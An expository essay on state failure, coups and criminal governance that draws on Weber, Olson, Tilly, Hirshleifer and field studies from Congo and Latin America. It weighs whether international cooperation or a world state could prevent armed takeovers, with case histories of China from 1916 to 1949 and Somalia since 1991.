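# Whether a world state or international cooperation can stop armed groups from seizing power when national governments fail

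## What it means for a government to fail, and what a world state would be

When a national government loses control of its police and army, other people start giving the orders, whether officers who have taken the presidential palace, a militia commander, or gang leaders. Political theory offers two broad remedies. Sovereign states can act together to stop or undo the takeover while keeping their independence, or all countries can live under a world state, a single government with its own force. A world state could treat the fall of a national capital much as a country today treats a mutiny in one of its provinces. Writers have argued about world government since ancient times, largely as a way to end war between states, but a remedy for war may not stop armed groups from seizing power within a country.

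Around midnight on a Friday in August 2026, young soldiers opened fire at the main airport of Niamey, Niger's capital, and fighting soon broke out near the presidential palace too. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) describes how the mutineers held out at the air base for hours, until loyal troops and a Russian force, the Africa Corps, beat them back. The surviving government was itself a junta that had taken power in a 2023 coup. So force decided who ruled Niger twice in about three years, with no involvement from courts or voters.

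### The monopoly on legitimate force

The usual starting point is *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture in which the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its means rather than its aims. A state exists where some body of people successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" over a given territory. The monopoly is on the right to authorise force, so people who are not officials, such as nightclub bouncers, may still use it as far as the state permits.

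In Weber's account, "legitimate" adds the condition that people must regard an authority as rightful, not just obey it, so a town that pays a militia out of fear has not made the militia legitimate. *Conceptualising state collapse* (Lambach, Johais and Bayer, 2015) leaves this condition out of its definition of the state because legitimacy is very hard to measure and most present-day states would struggle to meet Weber's standard. That seems right for counting collapses, but it helps less in judging a remedy, since the complaint against a junta is usually that it has no right to the armed forces it controls.

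### Failure, collapse, coups and rule by gangs

A power seizure means taking control of a government or territory by force and without lawful authority. It can happen in a state that works well or in one that barely exists, so separate terms are needed to describe the state's condition.

A state fails when its government can no longer enforce its rules and protect people in much of its territory. Côte d'Ivoire in 2004, when rebels held the north and the government held the south, is a fair example. State collapse is the extreme case, in which no central authority functions, as in Somalia in 1991.

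To distinguish the two, Lambach and his co-authors look at three capacities: making binding rules, controlling the means of violence, and collecting taxes. A state has collapsed when it has had no meaningful capacity in any of them for at least six months. Clear signs are that the government has left the capital or that its security forces cannot control the whole city. Starting from 87 countries, they identified 48 candidate periods between 1960 and 2007, studied each, and found 17 collapses, or about one every three years. Côte d'Ivoire was not counted because it had lost only two of the three capacities.

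The six-month rule excludes Rwanda in 1994, which met every other criterion, because the breakdown did not last long enough. The political scientist Jay Ulfelder, whose definition Lambach and his co-authors quote, requires only that a state fail to keep public order in its capital, or in half its territory, for 30 days in a row. The shorter threshold is probably better for planning a rescue, because in six months a great many people can die and whoever has taken over can consolidate control.

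When a government collapses, its territory often falls to warlords, who control an area through a private army and answer to no higher authority. The economist Mancur Olson distinguished "roving bandits", armed groups that plunder and move on, from "stationary bandits", who settle in one place and tax the people there.

A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove those who govern. It can happen without state failure, because the plotters generally want a working state to run. In Guinea-Bissau, in November 2025, officers arrested President Umaro Sissoco Embaló, stopped the announcement of election results and declared "total control" of the country, according to Ahram Online's *African Union calls for immediate release of G.Bissau president* (2025). The army's chief of staff announced the next day that he had taken the oath as leader. Opposition parties and outside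 observers suspected that Embaló had arranged the coup himself to escape defeat at the polls. He has always denied this.

Criminal governance is different again, and it affects far more people than collapse does. Benjamin Lessing's *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* (2020) defines it as a criminal organisation imposing rules or restrictions on people's behaviour. Pure extortion, where the only rule is to pay, does not count. In Medellín, Colombia, hundreds of neighbourhood gangs enforce property rights, tax local businesses and lend money at high interest. Lessing distinguishes this from rule by rebels, who usually want to replace the state or break away from it. Gangs seldom want either. The police can generally enter gang neighbourhoods at will, though this sometimes involves violence, and residents may still vote and pay taxes to the government.

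*Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe et al., 2025) estimates how many people live under criminal governance. It uses a 2020 survey of 18 countries that asked people whether criminal groups operated where they lived and, if so, what those groups did. About 14% answered that the groups kept order or reduced crime, which corresponds to between 77 and 101 million people. The survey asked loosely about "your municipality or neighborhood", so a few respondents may have been describing a distant part of their city, but the researchers think an undercount is more likely than an overcount.

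Their second finding is that, among places with criminal groups, the groups are more likely to govern where the state is more present. This fits poorly with the usual view that gangs fill gaps left by the state. The survey cannot show why the pattern exists. One possible reason comes from Medellín, where Blattman, Duncan and colleagues argue in *Gang rule* that gangs may keep a neighbourhood orderly and loyal to reduce arrests and drug seizures. If so, sending in more police gives gangs more reason to rule.

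### Why "failed state" is a disputed label

A state can fail at one job and carry on with the rest. Lessing describes a prison gang in João Pessoa, Brazil, that conquered a violent neighbourhood and then banned crimes against the state's social-service workers so that they would feel safe enough to resume their visits. The state had lost control of the neighbourhood but still delivered services there with the gang's permission, so neither "failed" nor "working" describes it well.

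The best-known indices of state fragility include measures such as infant mortality and deforestation, and Lambach and his co-authors complain that the resulting scores jumble together poverty, bad government and potential for conflict. A commentary from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, objected to one index that ranked Zimbabwe as the second-most failed state. Zimbabwe's government preyed on its opponents, but there was no civil war and the state had kept its monopoly on violence.

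Another objection is that "failure" suggests something once worked. NYU DRI's *Top 5 reasons why "failed state" is a failed concept* points out that almost all former colonies began independence without control of their whole territory, and many never gained it.

Call (2008) concluded in *The Fallacy of the 'Failed State'* that analysts should abandon the term "failed state" because they use it in such different ways that it is no longer very informative. Robert Rotberg defended the term in E-International Relations' *Failed States* as an early warning that identifies the countries in most urgent need of outside help, provided that the categories are objective.

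That defence faces a political difficulty. Grimm (2014) introduces a set of studies that treat the related label "fragile state" as an attempt by powerful states to describe reality in ways that suit their foreign policy. *Fragile states*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), warns that stretching the idea of fragility gives interveners more discretion and opens the way to more invasive interventions. Both remedies need somebody to declare that a government has failed before help can start, and that declaration may serve the interests of whoever makes it. It is safer to name which function has failed and where.

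### Two remedies, and the United Nations between them

Under cooperative globalism, states keep their sovereignty and act together through treaties, regional bodies and the United Nations. The phrase has no fixed scholarly definition, but the idea is old. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people need a sovereign over them but thought states could do without one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), he considered leagues of states lawful and "profitable for the time they last". In 1795, Immanuel Kant called for a federation of free states that would not seek state-like power over its members.

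Under this arrangement, help is voluntary. A treaty may oblige a government to send troops or cut off trade, but no higher authority can make it comply. Collective security, in which states treat an attack on one as an attack on all, has the same weakness. It is also better suited to invasions than to coups, in which the attackers are the victim's own army. States can also jointly run a territory for a time, which is called international administration or trusteeship.

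A world state is a single political authority with a monopoly on legitimate force over the whole earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia defines world government more loosely, as all humankind under one common political authority, but an authority without its own force could not retake a capital. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, who argues that political development ends in a world state, also builds on Weber's monopoly on legitimate force. A world state could be federal and leave most business to national governments. If one of them fell, the world state could use federal intervention, as existing federations do, and send its own forces or officials to rescue or replace the member's government. It could compel the other members to contribute and the fallen member to accept the help.

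The United Nations is somewhere between the two. On paper, its Security Council has broad powers, which *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter* (Levin, 2024) describes. The Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A coup is not on that list, so the Council has to find that a particular coup threatens the peace, and any of the five permanent members can veto the finding. It may then order measures short of force, such as sanctions, under Article 41. If these are inadequate, Article 42 allows it to use air, sea or land forces. Article 48 obliges members to carry out its decisions.

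The Council lacks the soldiers that Article 43 was supposed to supply. Every member promised to make forces available "on its call", but only under special agreements that the Council would negotiate and each country would ratify. In 1947 a committee of the permanent members' military chiefs agreed on 25 of 41 draft articles for the scheme but disagreed about the size of contributions. The Soviet Union wanted equal forces from each country, fearing that anything else would favour its Western rivals. The other four wanted each country to contribute according to its means. The Council never concluded any of the agreements, and in 1997 it dropped the item from its list of business.

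Even a complete set of agreements would not have made the United Nations a world state, because it would still have been far from having a monopoly on force. Its troops would have been national contingents on loan, and Article 51 preserves every state's right to defend itself until the Security Council has acted.

In practice the Council asks for volunteers and negotiates their contributions separately for each mission. When it approved a force for Haiti in 2023, it authorised states that had notified the Secretary-General of their participation to go, but it did not require any state to take part. Most of the volunteers have no vote on how the Council uses their personnel, and in July 2024 none of the seven largest contributors to peacekeeping had a seat on it. Peacekeepers also generally deploy with the consent of the parties, which is a problem after a coup, because the people in a position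 to consent may be the ones who carried it out.

### Three situations, and what would count as success

How much these distinctions matter depends on how many governments fail at once. If one fails, nearly two hundred others could help, and the difficulty is getting them to agree and to send that help. If many fail together, the likely helpers are occupied with problems at home, and a system that relies on volunteers may not find any. A world state could in principle move forces from calm regions to troubled ones, if enough calm regions remained.

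In the remaining situation, the world authority itself fails, and nobody outside it is left to help. History has only smaller-scale examples of this. Three of the 17 collapses that Lambach and his co-authors found, in Georgia, Tajikistan and Bosnia-Herzegovina, followed within about a year of the break-up of the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia. Both were federations, and some of the governments beneath the federal level collapsed after it did, though most did not.

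Success can mean that a seizure of power is deterred or reversed. Deterrence is the best outcome but the hardest to observe, because a plot that officers abandon in private leaves no record. Reversal is easier to see. In December 2025 soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had dissolved the government, as Michigan Public (2025) reported, and the interior minister declared the coup "foiled" the same day. In Guinea-Bissau, the seizure has not been reversed. The African Union suspended the country within days, until the return of constitutional order. A year later, allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026) found the military still in power, the main political leaders in exile, and the elections promised for 6 December 2026 postponed with no new date.

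The most demanding test is whether lawful order is restored and lasts after the helpers leave. Order can be restored without being lawful. Outside troops restored it in Niamey for a junta, and in São Paulo, according to Uribe and colleagues, a prison gang helped turn Brazil's murder capital into one of its safest cities. People there are much less likely to be killed than they were, which is an important gain, but a remedy with the same result would fail this test because the order would not be lawful.

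## How armed groups turn a collapse into lasting rule

When a government collapses, its soldiers stop getting paid but usually keep their rifles, and nobody guards the arms depots. Some soldiers go home, but others use their weapons to make a living, as demobilised troops did in early modern Europe when they turned to banditry. The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, suggests that turning to banditry often changed little for these troops, because kings had already expected their armies to live off civilians.

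Everyone else now needs protection, but Mancur Olson (1993) argues in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that people can't arrange it among themselves when the population is large. Someone who stands guard for a society of a million people bears the whole risk and gets about a millionth of the benefit, so hardly anybody volunteers. In a band of 50 or 100 people, each family's share of the benefit is large enough to be worth the trouble, and such bands normally keep order by agreement. According to Olson, nobody has ever found a large society that keeps order this way.

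Protection therefore comes mostly from people who already have weapons, and who may themselves be the main danger. Tilly defines a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it, whereas a legitimate protector has little control over the danger. After a collapse one militia can be both, guarding a village against the militia in the next valley and against its own men. Several groups may compete to sell or impose protection in the same villages. Drawing on the economic historian Frederic Lane, Tilly argues that the business tends towards monopoly, because competition between armed protectors generally raises costs and large forces provide protection more cheaply than small ones.

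### Why a bandit might settle down

Olson's theory began with a puzzle about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, yet most of them apparently much preferred him to the bandits he drove off. Under roving bandits, people stop producing things that can be carried off, and soon there is little left to steal. A stationary bandit robs the same people every year, so he gains by leaving them a reason to work and by stopping anyone else from robbing or killing them. Olson likens him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

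Martin McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, first published in 1996, worked out how far self-interest leads a bandit who can hold territory to limit his theft. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a district produces 100(1 − t) a year when the ruler taxes at rate t. It produces 100 with no tax and nothing if he takes everything, because then nobody works. His revenue, 100t(1 − t), is largest at t = 1/2, when the district produces 50 and he takes 25. At a rate of 60%, output would fall to 40 and his revenue to 24, so a ruler who cares only about his own revenue would stop at 50%.

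The same greed leads him to provide some public services, though too few. He receives half of any extra output, so he builds a road only if it adds at least two units to the district's output for each unit he spends. He would not build a road that added one and a half, even though the district would benefit, because he would get back less than he spent.

Olson applies the same arithmetic to democracy, deliberately assuming that elected politicians are just as selfish. A ruling majority can also vote itself other people's money, but its members earn a living in the district, so a high tax shrinks their earnings as well as the tax base. If the majority in the illustration earned a third of all after-tax income, its best tax rate would be 25%, and output would be 75 instead of 50. If it earned half, its best rate would be zero.

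All this assumes that the ruler expects to stay. If an armed group reaches a district with a harvest of 100 in the fields, planted by farmers who expected to keep it, the group can take it all and leave. Or it can settle and take 25 this year and in each later year that it still controls the district. If s is its chance of keeping control from one year to the next, the expected total from settling is 25 + 25s + 25s² + … = 25/(1 − s), which is more than 100 only if s is above 0.75. Settling is worth 250 if the group has a 90% chance of keeping control each year, but only 50, half as much as looting, if the chance is 50%.

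A commander who expects to last less than four years on average is better off looting. If he is impatient, the threshold is higher. Olson likewise concludes that an established dictator with no reason to care about future output has the incentives of a roving bandit and becomes one. He cites the many kings who confiscated property, repudiated loans and debased the coinage when they were short of time or money.

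### When rivals coexist and when one wins

Olson's settled ruler has already beaten his competitors. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) studied the earlier stage, when several groups seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Each group must divide its effort between producing things and fighting over them. Hirshleifer called this anarchy and argued that it can be a fairly stable order rather than chaos.

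The stability of anarchy depends on how much a military advantage increases a side's share of the prize. If two sides have forces F₁ and F₂, the first side's share is F₁ᵐ/(F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ). The exponent m measures decisiveness, or how strongly the shares respond to the balance of forces. With forces of 60 and 40, the stronger side gets 55% when m is 0.5, 60% when m is 1 and 77% when m is 3.

The difference grows over time because each side uses this year's winnings to pay for next year's fighters. The table extends the illustration to a second year, assuming both sides spend the same fraction of their winnings on forces.

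| Decisiveness (m) | Stronger side's share, year 1 | Year 2 | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 53% | Back towards equality |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | A lasting 60–40 split |
| 3 | 77% | 97% | One side takes nearly everything |

For Hirshleifer, contestants can coexist under anarchy only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, so that m is low enough, and each of them earns enough to survive. If either condition fails, anarchy may give way to a hierarchy or dissolve into what he calls "amorphy", a formless condition that seems close to Olson's world of roving bandits.

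Hills, forests and fortified towns probably keep decisiveness low, since a weak force can hold on to something there. Tilly's account of European kings fits this. The Tudors in England broke up the great lords' private armies and razed their fortresses. In France, Louis XIII and his minister Richelieu began destroying rebel castles in the 1620s. Richelieu soon declared that only the king could use force, but this took about another half-century to become true. An outside army of modest size might therefore settle a contest quickly on open ground but achieve very little in mountains.

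Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares the formula above, which depends on the ratio of forces, with one that depends on the difference between them. Under the ratio version, a side with no force gets nothing. Two rivals could never both disarm, because either could then take everything with a single gunman. Under the difference version, an unarmed side keeps some chance of success. Ewerhart's *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (2021) finds that the difference version can lead to peace, submission, insurgency or war, depending on the circumstances. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether armed groups can ever make peace without a superior over them, because the answer depends partly on an assumption about how battles work.

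### Coltan, gold and tax collectors in eastern Congo

The best evidence on how armed groups settle comes from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government has long struggled to control the countryside. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) reconstructs the yearly history of 239 villages and 411 nearby mining sites from 1995 onwards. Surveyors spent a week in each village, trained local "history specialists", interviewed households in private and compared the accounts. The study relies on people's imperfect memories of dates and prices because official statistics on who ruled these places hardly exist.

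Two price shocks made the study possible. In 2000 Sony announced that it would release the PlayStation 2 for Christmas. The console needed coltan, a bulky ore found in eastern Congo, and speculation pushed the ore's price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before the price collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose more slowly, mostly after 2006, and by 2012 cost up to six times as much as before. The actions of Congolese militias had little to do with either change, so it is easier to treat the prices as a cause of the militias' behaviour.

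In 2000 the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 in gold areas. Armed groups then set up at the coltan mines, where they blocked the roads out, inspected and taxed the porters' loads, and provided security. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, because coltan is too heavy for the region's bad roads and leaves by plane.

How much government people got from armed groups depended a good deal on how easily they could hide their income. Gold miners are much harder to tax than coltan miners. A coltan miner digs around 20 kilograms a day, which porters carry out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms. A day's gold weighs between a tenth of a gram and ten grams, and miners hide it, sometimes by swallowing it. When the price of gold rose, armed groups charged miners for permission to work and settled in the villages where the miners' families lived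 and spent the money, on average a ten-hour walk from the mine. There they taxed the food markets and were more likely to set up a tax administration. During the coltan boom, groups dismantled their village administrations because they could collect more on the road from the mine.

The NDC-R, a Congolese militia, built many of the institutions of a state. In September 2017 it had 2,377 fighters and administrators, about 2,000 Kalashnikovs and control of 108 villages. It took a census to collect its monthly poll tax, and it taxed businesses at 10% of turnover, a rate it chose to compete with the Congolese state's. It had a logo, an anthem and its own legal system, under which it punished theft, sexual offences and tax evasion.

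Whether residents benefited depended on which armed group ruled them. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving into a village. Welfare rose under militias with local roots and under Congolese army soldiers running illegal protection rackets on their own account. It did not reliably rise under groups tied to foreign interests, which accounted for 37% of the 615 periods of settled rule in the data. This does not fit a simple reading of Olson, because even if settled rule raises output, as it may, a ruler who cares nothing for the residents can take all of the gain.

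Armed groups may choose places that are about to get richer, which would bias comparisons like this. Sánchez de la Sierra therefore also looked at villages that armed groups left because of a 2003 peace agreement rather than for local reasons. Militias still appeared beneficial and the main foreign-linked group did not.

### What happens when settled rulers expect to leave

Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021) used the same villages to test Olson's point about time in *On the Ends of the State*. They studied the FDLR, an armed group with roots among the perpetrators of the 1994 Rwandan genocide and a reputation for great brutality. Yet by 2008 it was taxing all 18 of the sampled villages it controlled in and around Basile district, and it rarely pillaged them. Its poll tax brought in about $500 a year per village, and pillage about $83.

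In March 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations sent 30,000 soldiers to drive the FDLR out. The operation cut the share of these villages paying FDLR taxes from 100% in 2008 to 10% in 2011. But the FDLR regrouped in a nearby forest, and the army could not guard every village. The fighters came back at night for half an hour or an hour at a time, took what they could and forced villagers to carry it. A member of an armed group told the researchers that those who prefer to pillage do so "because they know they cannot stay." The FDLR had pillaged about 5% of the villages a year before the operation, and the figure reached 34% afterwards. By 2011 pillage was bringing in around $800 a year per village.

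The researchers found little evidence that the attacks were punishment for helping the army or part of a wider change in FDLR strategy. Still, the study covers one operation against one group in a small area, so local peculiarities could have affected the size of the result. The direction of the effect is more convincing because it matches Olson's prediction and the fighters' own accounts.

Intervening troops who drive out an armed group but can't protect the villages afterwards may lead the group to loot villages it used to tax. In the published version of the study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn and colleagues report that rebels did not turn to plunder when the state bargained with them, but that the bargaining damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

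Olson's theory is less convincing for rulers who want something other than revenue. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits but did not behave like profit-maximisers. Olson partly allowed for this, since he thought dictators did most of their damage by pursuing military power, prestige and larger domains, rather than by building palaces. But a ruler who kills his own taxpayers in vast numbers does not fit the rancher comparison. The Congolese evidence supports Olson for groups that live by taxing villages, but it is much weaker evidence about a movement that has captured a whole country and wants to remake it.

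### Settled rule without a collapse

In Latin America, armed groups govern on a large scale while the state is still working. *Criminal Governance in Latin America* estimates from survey data that 77–101 million people live under their rule. As a check, Uribe, Lessing and colleagues reweighted the survey to match each country's population more closely. This lowered the estimate to 67–90 million, but even the lowest figure is about one in nine people in the region.

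"Live with" is broader than "live under". Someone in a quiet street beside a gang's territory may benefit from its ban on robbery without having to obey the gang. A 2023 survey in Colombia asked people whether they had to obey an organised crime group's rules, and 14% said yes. The survey behind the regional estimate had found only 9% of Colombians living with any criminal governance, the broader category, which is one reason to think the regional total is too low.

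Most criminal groups never govern. Between 52% and 58% of people in the region live near one, but only 12% to 16% report that it governs. So a monopoly or near-monopoly on local crime may give a gang a reason to keep order but doesn't guarantee that it will. Where gangs do govern, residents seem to draw Olson's distinction themselves. Salvadorans who make regular payments to the MS-13 gang call them "rent" and use "extortion" only for a single, occasional demand. In line with this usage, people who reported criminal governance were relatively unlikely to report extortion.

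Armed groups can create real order, as in São Paulo. In their introduction to a set of essays also called *Criminal Governance in Latin America*, David Smilde and Camilo Nieto-Matiz note that recent falls in violence have in many cases come from rival criminal networks consolidating their rule rather than from government policy.

### Tilly's comparison with organised crime

A militia that can hold a census or a gang that can lower the murder rate is harder to distinguish from a state. Tilly argues that in Europe, states differed from such groups mostly in scale and success. He places banditry, piracy, gang warfare, policing and war on a single continuum. Rulers fought their rivals to gain or keep territory. To fund their wars, they taxed, borrowed and protected the merchants who could lend to them, and all of this required permanent officials. National states grew out of this process, although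 nobody had set out to build them.

Tilly uses an example from Lane to show how rulers profited from protection. A prince who needs 50 million pounds to hold off his enemies and keep his subjects in line, but extracts 75 million, makes 25 million in "tribute". Protection costs and tribute depend on who owns the government. If citizens in general owned it, its managers would keep both low. A monarch would seek the most tribute. Managers who owned the government would pay themselves well and charge a high price on top. Tilly identifies this case with a military junta.

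He said the essay offered "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name", and warned that poor countries in the twentieth century did not much resemble Europe in the sixteenth or seventeenth. One difference that probably matters a good deal is that European rulers needed their subjects' taxes, so when subjects resisted, rulers had to concede protection and limits on their own power. A modern armed group that gets its weapons from a foreign patron, or its income from a mine, has less reason to bargain with the people it rules.

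The comparison explains well where order comes from, but it is less helpful for judging whether anyone has a right to rule. Tilly prefers a cynical definition of legitimacy from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, in which an authority is legitimate to the extent that other authorities are likely to back its decisions, and the opinions of its subjects matter much less. By that standard, foreign governments can help make a junta legitimate by dealing with it, whereas Weber's standard requires the junta's subjects to accept its rule.

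People can be better off under an armed group that they don't think has any right to rule them. The Congolese households regarded village self-defence militias as legitimate in 75% of cases and the army's racketeers in 69%, but regional militias in only 20%. Yet the regional militias accounted for the measured gain in welfare from militia rule. The village militias gave weaker protection and showed no clear effect on welfare.

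Subjects also can't easily get rid of a settled ruler. They may be numerous and unhappy, but each faces the same calculation as the volunteer guard in a society of a million, bearing the full risk of rebelling for a tiny share of the benefit. Olson therefore expects most overthrown autocrats to be replaced by another autocrat. He thinks democracy is most likely to emerge on its own where no leader is strong enough to defeat the rest, as in England after the civil wars and the revolution of 1688–89. The rivals must also live mixed together, because if each has a separate territory, the likely result is several small autocracies, which is roughly what a collapse tends to produce.

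Olson also mentions that outside powers can impose democracy. After the Second World War, the victorious democracies more or less required West Germany, Japan and Italy to adopt democratic institutions as a condition of independence. They could do so because they had already defeated and occupied those countries, and few of the states that might help after a collapse today would commit to a war and occupation on that scale.

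## Who took control after past collapses

Olson expected most fallen autocrats to give way to another autocrat, or to several small ones. Past collapses allow only a rough test of this because there have been so few. *The Causes of State Collapse* (Lambach, Johais and Bayer, 2015) identifies 17 between 1960 and 2007. It excludes Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, where foreign armies brought down the state, and studies the other 15, nine of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

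The dataset covers only states that had lost control of rules, violence and taxes for at least six months. Where a loss is not obvious, *Conceptualising state collapse* counts it if two of three weaker signs are present. For example, a state has lost control of violence if other armed groups command large parts of the country and its security forces have in practice become private militias.

The six-month rule excludes Iran in 1978 and Ethiopia in 1991, as it does Rwanda in 1994, because their collapses were too brief. It leaves out countries where one group won quickly, so the dataset leans towards long contests with no early winner. In nearly all of the 15 cases, the fighting was over who should govern the whole country. Secession was part of the conflict only in Congo in 1960.

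Lambach and his co-authors date each case by the year it began, which is useful for studying why states collapse but not how collapses end. The political scientists Iqbal and Starr (2015), who also define failure as the complete collapse of central authority, are a better guide to endings. Most of the states they studied recovered within a year, some took five or six years, and a few took up to fifteen. Their list is longer, with 30 countries between 1946 and 2010, and it includes Côte d'Ivoire and Ethiopia, which are not in the six-month dataset. Many of the quick recoveries are probably episodes too short or too partial to meet the stricter definition. "Recovery" means only that a country has governing institutions again, which a junta or a victorious rebel army can provide.

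Starr and Iqbal's *State Failure and the International Community* (2016) reports that collapses were shorter and relapses rarer in countries that had open economies and belonged to international organisations, although neither factor made a first collapse less likely. This mildly supports the case for international cooperation, but these countries may have had better prospects to begin with, and it is hard to separate the two explanations with so few cases.

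Lambach and his co-authors had only 15 collapses to study, so they compared them with crises that had not ended in collapse, both in similar countries and in the same country at another time. For instance, they compared Somalia in 1991 with Niger in 1990 and with Somalia in 1978. One recurring factor was that political groups had armed themselves before the state collapsed, usually combined with another factor such as extreme poverty or falling revenue. Unofficial militias were present in nine of the 15 collapses but in only one of the 15 similar countries. So the groups that fight over a collapsed state have often organised beforehand, which gives outsiders some warning.

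Fifteen cases can show that collapse doesn't always end the same way, but they are too few to establish how likely each ending is. If five of them had ended in conquest by one group, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 12% to 62%. That interval also assumes the cases are independent, yet Georgia and Tajikistan both collapsed after the Soviet Union broke up. The histories of individual countries show more about how one group wins, or why none does.

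### China from 1916 to 1949

China's last imperial dynasty fell in 1912, and power passed to Yuan Shikai, the general who commanded the country's best army. Yuan became president, tried to make himself emperor, faced a revolt in the provinces and died in June 1916. The ministries in Beijing kept working, and foreign governments still recognised them. But the chain of command over the army broke, because the other generals would not obey any one successor.

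Yuan's former officers split into rival cliques, while other commanders ruled provinces in the south and west. The cliques fought for Beijing in 1920, 1922 and 1924 because whoever held the capital gained diplomatic recognition and a claim on customs revenue. Most warlords paid their soldiers from land taxes, tolls on goods and opium. Some collected the land tax years in advance, as Olson's theory predicts rulers will do when they doubt they will stay in power. Japan also lent heavily to the Beijing government in 1917 and 1918 and later backed Zhang Zuolin, the warlord of Manchuria.

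The Nationalist party built a rival army in the southern city of Guangzhou with Soviet weapons, money and advisers. In July 1926 its commander, Chiang Kai-shek, began the Northern Expedition with about 100,000 men against warlord armies several times that size. His forces took Shanghai and Nanjing in March 1927 and Beijing in June 1928. Chiang won partly by fighting and partly by bargaining with warlords, many of whom changed sides and brought their troops with them. Japanese officers had assassinated the warlord Zhang Zuolin, and in December 1928 his son accepted the Nationalist government, which nominally reunified China.

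The bargains that made the campaign quick also left China only partly unified, because warlords who joined kept their armies and much of their tax revenue. When Chiang tried to shrink those armies in 1929, several commanders rebelled, including Feng Yu-hsiang, the warlord who had puzzled Olson. Chiang won the war that followed in 1930, which involved more than a million soldiers, but his government firmly controlled only a group of provinces around the lower Yangtze. The Communists, his allies until he turned on them in April 1927, survived in rural areas that he could not hold.

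Foreign powers then influenced the outcome more than they had in the warlord years. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded much of the rest of China from 1937. The war drained the Nationalists' army and finances, while the Communists expanded behind Japanese lines. After Japan's surrender, the United States armed and funded the Nationalists, and Soviet forces in Manchuria let the Communists obtain large stocks of Japanese weapons. The Communists won the civil war and proclaimed the People's Republic on 1 October 1949, 33 years after Yuan's death.

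The Communists' victory gave China a government with a monopoly on force. About a decade later, that government's policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, more than the warlords had. So the end of armed competition is a poor measure of success on its own.

### Somalia since 1991

Mohamed Siad Barre, who had ruled Somalia since a coup in 1969, kept power by playing clans off against one another. Rebel movements, some with Ethiopian support, drove him out of Mogadishu in January 1991. *Warum Staaten zusammenbrechen* ("Why States Collapse"; Lambach, Johais and Bayer, 2016) reports that the victorious rebels could not agree on a new political order, and the country split into small domains under warlords, clan elders and armed groups. Hostile factions divided even the capital. For more than two decades Somalia had almost no state administration.

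Most of the armed men in Somalia belonged to clan militias. Their leaders paid them with loot at first and later with income from tolls, ports, airstrips and the fees aid agencies paid for guards and transport. War and drought produced a famine in 1991–92 that probably killed more than 200,000 people. A United Nations operation helped feed the survivors but left in 1995 without restoring a government.

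Mogadishu's traders had to pay a different militia at each checkpoint. From the late 1990s, many of them stopped paying the warlords and instead financed the militias of local Islamic courts, which offered more predictable protection. In June 2006 the courts defeated a coalition of warlords whom the United States had been paying to pursue suspected terrorists. The courts reunited the capital for the first time since 1991, removed the checkpoints, reopened the port and airport, and soon controlled most of the south. This looks much like the drift towards monopoly that Tilly described.

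The courts' rule lasted about six months. Ethiopia, which saw them as a threat, invaded in December 2006 to support a transitional government that Somali politicians had formed in Kenya two years earlier. The courts' forces quickly collapsed, but one of their militias, al-Shabaab, survived and became a far more formidable insurgency. African Union troops began arriving in 2007 and helped push it out of Mogadishu in 2011. No one can know whether the courts would have governed moderately or for long, and their hardliners were already talking of war with Ethiopia. But the invasion broke up the only Somali group in the south that had come close to a monopoly on force, and more war followed.

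At the start of 2026, thirty-five years after Barre's fall, nobody had reunited Somalia. The country has had a constitution, a parliament and a partly functioning government since 2012. That government held Mogadishu and many of the larger southern towns with help from African Union soldiers. Al-Shabaab held much of the countryside and collected taxes even from businesses in government areas. Puntland and Jubaland, two of the federation's regional states, had broken with the federal government over elections and the constitution.

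In the north-west, by contrast, elders and leaders of the region's main rebel movement met in the town of Burao in 1991, and on 18 May Somaliland declared independence. *Why States Fail & How States Recover* (2014), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, emphasises that local people ran and financed this conference and a later one in Borama, bringing their own food and shelter for weeks or months. It contrasts this with a "rent-seeking peace", in which participants take part for the money that comes with talks.

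The Borama conference of 1993 set up a government for Somaliland with an upper house of clan elders. Fighting between clan militias continued on and off until about 1996. The government made peace partly by putting militiamen on its payroll, using loans from local merchants and duties from the port of Berbera. Somaliland has since held competitive elections, and in 2024 an opposition candidate won the presidency and took office peacefully. But in 2023 the government lost control of the eastern town of Las Anod to local clan forces who wanted to remain part of Somalia.

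One explanation for Somaliland's success is that, without recognition, it received little of the foreign money that factions elsewhere fought over. Unlike the south, it also had a single predominant clan family and a main rebel movement that had already won. An outside power could not easily reproduce those conditions in Mogadishu.

### Whether Somalis were better off without a state

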